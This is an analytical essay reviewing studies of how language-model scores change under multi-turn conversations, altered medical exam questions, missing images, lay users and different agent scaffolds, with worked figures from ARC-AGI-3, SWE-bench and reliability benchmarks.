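The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and split each instruction into pieces. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. He gains 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the conversation version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, his speed and the target of 60. The melting comes last in the listed order. By then, a model may already have used the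 speed and the target to answer "3 hours", and it has to abandon that answer.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The model could answer, ask a question or discuss the task. A program checked every attempted answer, and one correct answer at any point counted as success. This scoring favours the conversations, because a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one attempt. The experiment covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. It used 15 models and ten runs per instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

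Every model did worse in conversation on every task, and scores fell by 39% on average. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. When the models got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original scores, so the cutting and rephrasing did little harm.

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores, which is close to its best result. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71, but its 10th percentile fell from 70 to 20, so its unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

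Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lost consistency rather than ability, but their definitions of aptitude and unreliability make that result more likely. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong, and on those a model needs just two successes in ten to get an aptitude of 100. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as unreliability. Aptitude, which is similar to pass@k, shows that the models could still sometimes do the tasks, but it is a very lenient measure of ability.

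### What goes wrong in a conversation

The total length of the text can't be the main cause. Every task fitted into 20,000 tokens, most needed fewer than 8,000, and the same information caused little trouble when given in one message. Two further experiments with the four right-or-wrong tasks narrow down the possible causes.

| How the model gets the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
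| The original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, each time repeating the earlier ones | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The recap contains everything in the single message, and the model has already had several attempts. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the single message, so something in the earlier conversation must have hurt its performance. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then stick to their own wrong answers. The models also give too much weight to the first and last turns. Reasoning models wrote replies that were 33% longer on average, which gave them more opportunities to make unfounded assumptions.

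By contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, unlike the detail about the melting snowballs, which changes the whole answer.

Turning down the randomness cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in a single exchange, but barely helped in conversations, where the figure stayed at about 30, because one different word early on can change everything that follows. Laban and colleagues advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one, with everything they have said so far in a single message.

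The study's simulated user is unrealistic because it never objects to a wrong answer. Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, since real people can be vaguer and don't always end up supplying all the information. But real people can also correct a model when it's wrong, which might bring it back on track sooner. The study didn't test whether such corrections help.

### Newer models and attempts at a cure

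The 15 models are all from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have the same problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the four right-or-wrong tasks with newer models, and put the pieces in a logical order to rule out a jumbled explanation as the cause. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91% with full instructions to 48.5% in conversation. (The paper's summary gives 92.7% for full instructions, which doesn't match its scores for the four tasks.) The score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

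Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. A model may, for example, treat a user's next remark as approval of its last answer. They added a second model, a "mediator", that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the main model answers. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9% with the mediator, compared with 53.6% without help, 54.7% with a plain summary of the conversation and 56.5% with a tool that stores and looks up facts.

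Forgetting therefore seems to be a small part of the problem. The mediator used rules that another model had derived from a few failed conversations. One published rule was to use only what the user had said and ignore the assistant's replies. This fits the recap result, where the model's own earlier answers were the most likely source of trouble.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that neither bigger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because users leave out necessary information. Their argument doesn't apply to this benchmark, where the user has supplied everything by the end, though it may hold for many real conversations. Later training results in *Found in Conversation* (2026) also count against the argument. Its method, in which models teach themselves to handle such conversations, closed 75% to 100% of the gap between receiving all the information at once and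 receiving it in pieces, although the smallest model became somewhat worse at single-message tasks.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running record of the task instead of rereading the whole conversation. The training used only GSM8K problems split into pieces, but the models also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. The improvement remained when the models could read the full conversation at test time, so the training had apparently taught them more than how to use a shorter text.

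Splitting a question into pieces can accidentally change how much work is left for the model under test. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the method to questions that take several linked facts to answer, such as one about a series created by the voice of a certain cartoon character. The model that split the questions sometimes revealed an intermediate answer or turned a clue into a direct question. To prevent these mistakes, the researchers tightened the rules and checked every set of pieces by hand.

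## Medical questions outside the exam format

A medical exam question supplies every fact at once and usually lists the right answer among four or five options. GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national medical examination, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. Scores like these have led to calls for hospitals to start using the models. But outside an exam, people may explain a problem bit by bit, they often leave things out, and they don't provide a list of possible answers. Several groups of researchers have therefore removed parts of the exam format to see how much the scores depend on it.

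### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a collection drawn from the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician judged that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions, and those became the test.

Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes one altered question about a newborn whose foot turns inwards, a condition that usually corrects itself. The correct option was originally "Reassurance". The altered version replaces it with "None of the other answers" and leaves the rest of the question unchanged.

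Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text and table give different figures for the three middle rows. The text gives drops of 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. In both, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer questions correctly.

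The two versions of the question set different tasks, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both because the medicine hasn't changed. In the original, the model only has to see that reassurance is better than the alternatives, while in the altered version it has to conclude that every remaining option is wrong, rather than merely second best. Many exam questions ask for the *most* appropriate next step, which rewards picking the best option available. The clinician's rejection of 32 questions suggests that a remaining option was often still defensible.

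A habit of choosing the most plausible option would explain the drop better than simple memorisation. A model that had memorised "Reassurance" as the answer would have a good reason to choose "None of the other answers" once "Reassurance" was no longer an option.

The study had no human control group, which would have helped show how much harder the altered questions are. If doctors' scores fell from 90% to 75%, o3-mini's loss would be about normal, and only the larger losses would need a special explanation. If doctors' scores hardly fell, the case against the models would be much stronger. Such comparisons are feasible. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* compared ChatGPT-5, which scored 79.2%, with 153 physicians, who averaged 72.5%, on the same 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam, although those questions were unaltered.

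Newer models lose much less. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, made the same change to 100 MedQA questions.

| Model | Original questions | Options shuffled | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 94% |

Shuffling the options didn't measurably hurt any model's performance. The results with the correct answer removed aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's, because Afrasyab's prompt warned the models that the answer might not be listed. Afrasyab also doesn't mention having a clinician check the altered questions, so some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable. The models did worse on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, where they chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time when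 the right one was removed.

### Exam questions without options

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the answer options from 2,576 exam questions and had twelve models answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer matched the official one. The average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least about 24 points. *MRI-Eval* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 97.1% to 60.3%, for GPT-5.4 on questions about MRI scanners.

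Part of that drop is just the loss of lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, then

score with options = k + (1 − k) / 4

With k at 50.9%, the score would be 63.2%, so guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 probably come partly from recognising right answers that the model couldn't produce unaided, and from ruling out wrong ones. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it.

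Some of the loss may also come from questions that can't be answered fairly without their options. A question that asks which of the following statements is true has no single answer without the statements, and Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their sets. The grading seems sound, since an independent expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts.

The two versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest without answer options. The study's cost figures imply that it got about 66% right, down from about 90% with them.

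Nananukul and Kejriwal also checked for contamination by showing the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. When given the options, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Without the options, the gap was 14.5 points. Memory could have helped, though easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it couldn't reconstruct, so memory of the questions can't explain most of the scores.

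### Missing and misleading pictures

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, with and without the accompanying medical images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the New England Journal questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA's. Gu and colleagues conclude that many of the JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone. A model can legitimately do well on those without the image, so a high score on them is little evidence that it can read a scan.

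The researchers then picked out 175 New England Journal questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Many ask only "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, random guessing would get 20% right.

| Change to the options | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% | 37.1% | 67.4% |
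| Shuffled | 32.0% | 70.9% | 33.1% | 70.3% |
| One wrong option becomes "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% | 45.7% | 69.7% |
| Two wrong options come from other questions | 29.2% | 73.7% | 35.4% | 73.7% |
| All four wrong options come from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% | 17.1% | 92.6% |

Both models did far better than chance without the image. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised questions and used clues in the options. A model that had memorised each correct diagnosis should still have picked it out from four unrelated ones, but in the last row accuracy fell to chance. The models apparently relied on the original options as a set. With the image, unrelated options made the question much easier, as they would for a person.

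The evidence from shuffling the answer options is weak. After shuffling, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points without the image and gained 4.6 points with it. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign that the model relied on the position of the options, but suggest that chance may explain the gain. The loss comes to ten questions and the gain to eight, so chance could explain both. Shuffling made no difference to o4-mini's score without the image.

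"Unknown" was arguably the best choice when the image was missing, yet offering it raised most models' scores. Someone who guesses among five options and never picks "Unknown" improves their odds from one in five to one in four, which would account for a gain about the size of GPT-5's. But the prompt told the models to reply only with an option, and a model that follows this instruction has to guess. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, which was probably the safest behaviour, and its score of 3.4% was the lowest in the test.

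For 40 other questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to revise answers when the evidence changes, but their published examples give this interpretation mixed support. One question originally showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the researchers substituted a cerebral aneurysm image, all five models switched to Paget disease, a bone disorder. The models had responded to the new image but misread it, unless the image itself was misleading. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement images may have been harder to read.

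The models' stated reasons were often unreliable. The researchers found correct answers supported by false claims, including descriptions of features in images the model had never received. In other cases, a model misread the image and then reasoned carefully from the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image, at least for these models from 2025 and earlier.

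### The same models in the hands of the public

In all these tests, the model received a case written up by a professional. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), ordinary people described the case instead.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each from five options, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who imagined themselves in the scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at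 home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
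| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of success at naming conditions were 1.76 times as high as those of the participants who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

The middle rows show that information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants added more later. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants ended up naming an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct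 suggestions.

The models working alone had a complete, well-organised description of the case, though they still had to separate the relevant facts from irrelevant details about the patient's life. A participant had to decide which symptoms to mention, which is hard without medical training. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and got advice to seek emergency care. The other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset was an important detail, but even without it the symptoms could have meant meningitis.

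The gap in naming conditions probably overstates the problem. One match was enough to count as correct, which favours long lists, and a model asked for all relevant conditions may well name more than the participants' average of 1.33. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five. On that measure, the models averaged 56.3% alone, while the participants' overall rate was 43.0%. That drop is still substantial, but the models weren't especially good at this part of the task even alone.

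Common substitutes for human testing did not reveal the problem. The models usually scored higher on related MedQA questions than the participants did on the scenarios, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people found hard. This is a reason for caution about other studies that use simulated users, including the one in which Laban and colleagues split up instructions.

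The participants were acting out a script. The data come from August to October 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model, so the results are a poor guide to how people would do with the models of late 2026.

### Newer systems and more realistic cases

The findings for newer systems are mixed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. Vague descriptions from patients can't explain this result, because clinicians wrote the cases.

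Researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real primary care consultations. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, while the worst made more than 40. Models also seem to do better once most of the evidence is available. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) summarises a study in which models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on. At that early stage, they tended to settle on one answer too soon.

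Other results are more encouraging. In 2025, Google researchers reported a randomised test in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios and described their symptoms by text chat. Twenty primary care physicians put the right diagnosis first in 66% of cases. A version of PaLM 2 that Google had trained further for the task did so in 78%. The right diagnosis was among the first three guesses in 76% of the physicians' cases and 90% of the model's. The physicians weren't used to working by text chat, which probably held them back.

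The Google result shows that a model can get the facts it needs by asking for them. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, recommends that chatbots do this when they advise patients. But the test measured the model's own diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether a real patient would have understood the advice and acted on it. Bean's participants failed to understand or act on about half of the models' correct suggestions.

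Some skills also hold up when the description of a case changes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max were equally good at recognising urgent cases when the researchers altered the patient's story. Emotional language had a larger effect on GPT-5, lowering one of its scores by 39%.

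To test whether newer models notice missing information, Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A model failed if it answered confidently as if it had all the information. When judged by models from the other three companies, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, its failure rate was only 14%.

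Those rates could be too high or too low. In a sample that Afrasyab checked, 14 of the 33 shortened prompts were still answerable, so a confident reply to them may have been fine. But the AI judges were more lenient than doctors. They approved 66% to 84% of 50 responses, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

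## Agents whose tools and surrounding software change

An agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads the current state of a task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or runs out of time. The action is often a call to a tool, so an agent can look for a fact it lacks, whereas a medical chatbot depends on the patient to supply it. For example, an airline's agent might look up a booking, read that the ticket is refundable and then issue the refund.

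The model only produces text. The scaffold, which many companies call a harness, turns that text into a real database query and puts the answer into the next prompt. It can also prompt the model to plan before acting and check the model's output afterwards. An agent's score can therefore change when the scaffold changes, even if the model and the task stay the same.

### Games without instructions

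ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games, offers the clearest evidence of this. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, also runs ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles in the worked example of the jaggedness index. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so neither fast reflexes nor general knowledge should help much. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already discovered.

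ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first try. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the number the agent took, then

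level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level. The official test stops an agent at five times the human figure, so completing a level earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose the median person needs 20 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions but never completes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, and

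game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 20%

Each level's baseline includes only people who completed that level, so the standard is demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 games that it keeps private. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, at 0.5%. If every game had five levels, an agent could get that score by completing the first level of four games at human speed and no other levels.

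### A scaffold built for three games

Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build scaffolds for three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves, because a long series of grids quickly fills a model's context. With this scaffold, the agent solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

ARC Prize then tried the scaffolds on the full public set of 25 games, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without Duke's scaffold.

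ARC Prize concluded that a scaffold's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. Its example supports only the weaker claim that success does not always carry over. The scaffold helped enormously on TR87 and not at all on another game. Neither was among the three games its designers had seen, and two games are too few to show which result is more typical.

ARC Prize also concluded that models have no trouble perceiving the grids, since Opus 4.6 could play TR87 from the same images of the game, encoded in the same way. But Duke's scaffold let the model process those grids with code, which may have got around a weakness in perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives another reason to doubt ARC Prize's conclusion. It closely imitated five public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five imitations. The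 same model had scored 0.4% on ARC Prize's private games. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public games are easier, some of the spatial logic couldn't be reproduced in text, and completing a level is a lower bar than completing it efficiently. Even so, the grids were probably a large part of the problem for that model.

Later results show that systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can work on unseen games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses private games, with a score of 72.56%. This doesn't show that such a system would be useful beyond games of this kind, which was ARC Prize's other concern.

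Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is for the harder private games and the 100% is for the public ones. ARC Prize has released a program that also gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made.

### What the model gets to keep

A scaffold can also raise scores without containing any strategy for the games. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the private games. ARC Prize's scaffold kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters.

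OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, when the history got too long, replaced the older part with a summary, a method called compaction. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize tested both approaches on the private games when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In its "standard" scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores below, along with the costs (to the nearest $100):

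| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

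With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard scaffold. It was also cheaper at every setting, but the 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

In the standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible replies, which the standard scaffold keeps.

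Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. The adapter added another 37 points to Astra's score. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

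The next table combines launch scores from *ARC-AGI-3*, later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal's figures for the standard scaffold. The first three results date from before ARC Prize adopted the adapter.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
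| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(*Results* doesn't name the scaffold behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions only these two, and Fable's standard score was 81.2%.)

The choice of scaffold changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about two points with the adapter and trails it by 11 in the standard scaffold. Fable may be better at writing useful notes for itself, though nobody has tested that directly.

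Smaller models from the same months still score near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.8% on it, despite scoring 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Even within one family of tests, a model that can solve puzzles from a few examples may still fail when it has to find out the rules by acting.

### Coding agents and the reports they receive

A coding agent relies heavily on what the person reporting a problem has written. The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench, uses real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the agent receives an issue report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to that code.

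*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a review by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches that GPT-4 produced in a scaffold called SWE-agent. For 32.67% of the patches, the issue report already contained the complete solution. An ordinary user who writes that the export button has stopped working doesn't supply the corrected code, so GPT-4's score on these reports probably overstates how well it would have handled such a request. To measure the difference, researchers would have to rewrite each report as a plain request without changing the code or the tests.

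Changing the project is another way to test a coding agent. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports results on newer issues, some from projects in SWE-bench and others from projects outside it. The best combination of model and scaffold resolved 22.96% of the issues from SWE-bench projects and 18.89% of those from other projects. The other projects were smaller, averaging 68,000 lines of code against 223,000, so their issues should, if anything, have been easier. Contamination or a scaffold tuned on SWE-bench could explain the four-point gap, and some of it could be chance.

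The same study suggests that a scaffold might turn some failed attempts into successes. In SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 17.67% of a smaller set of issues and GPT-4.1 resolved 16.33%. But only 84.67% of Claude's patches could be applied, compared with 95% of GPT-4.1's. Among the patches that did apply, Claude's success rate was about 21% and GPT-4.1's about 17%. A scaffold that checked each patch and asked for a new one when it didn't apply might have widened Claude's lead. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how well the coding agents of late 2026 perform.

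### Broken tools, renamed fields and reworded requests

Agents at work also have to cope with tools that fail or change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, running code and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

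They ran every task five times. If p̂ is the share of those runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task the agent always completes scores 1, and so does one it always fails, because the score measures repeatability, not accuracy. Under pass^k, by contrast, only repeated success raises the score. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The scale is severe enough that an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every run of every task would average about 0.71 for consistency.

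For robustness, they changed the conditions and compared accuracy before and after:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change:

- **Faults:** With a probability of 20%, they made tools time out, refuse access or return errors.
- **Environment:** They renamed the tools' parameters, reordered the fields in their output and changed the format of dates and responses.
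- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, retrying after errors and reading renamed fields correctly. Rewording the request lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models, though the latest models did modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than paraphrases. A possible reason is that an agent gets an error message when a tool fails but not when it misunderstands an instruction. The researchers also caution that their tests cover only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet in practice.

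Consistency was low across all the models. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had solved on the first, even though the researchers turned off random token selection wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how servers do their calculations when busy can still change the output. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to solve a task.

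Overall reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness to faults and environment changes makes up two-ninths of that average, and it had little room to rise because most models were already near the top on both. Consistency made little progress despite having plenty of room. But a third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes the same steps each time, so an agent that reaches the right answer by a new route loses points. That penalty may suit a company that has to audit its agents better than someone who only needs the right answer.

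Renaming a tool's fields barely affected these agents, but discarding GPT-6 Astra's reasoning lowered its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. Renaming a field doesn't remove any information, but when reasoning is deleted, the model has to work it out again and may no longer have access to the observations behind it.

### Whether to score the model or the whole system

If a scaffold can add that much, it is unclear how much of the resulting skill belongs to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues for testing the model with as little help as possible. The benchmark is meant to measure general intelligence, and a scaffold designed for a particular kind of game reflects its designers' intelligence as well as the model's. The paper also argues that models should face the games as the human testers did, without training, strategies or tools. Using a single minimal scaffold also makes models from different companies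 comparable. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold as fair on these grounds.

OpenAI and NVIDIA treat the whole system as the thing to measure. NVIDIA describes a language model as only one component of an agent. OpenAI argues that no test measures a model in isolation, because someone always has to choose the settings, and that the fairest settings are the ones its customers use. Employers likewise judge accountants on the work they do with spreadsheets. Someone deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds needs to know how often the complete system fails.

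The comparison with human testers partly supports both sides. The testers had no notebook or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, so removing a model's reasoning after every action gives it a handicap that no tester had. A scaffold that restores this memory supplies no knowledge of the game, and Astra's 99.9% on private games is good evidence that the model could work out the rules. ARC Prize's replay program, at the other extreme, contains all the moves and needs no model.

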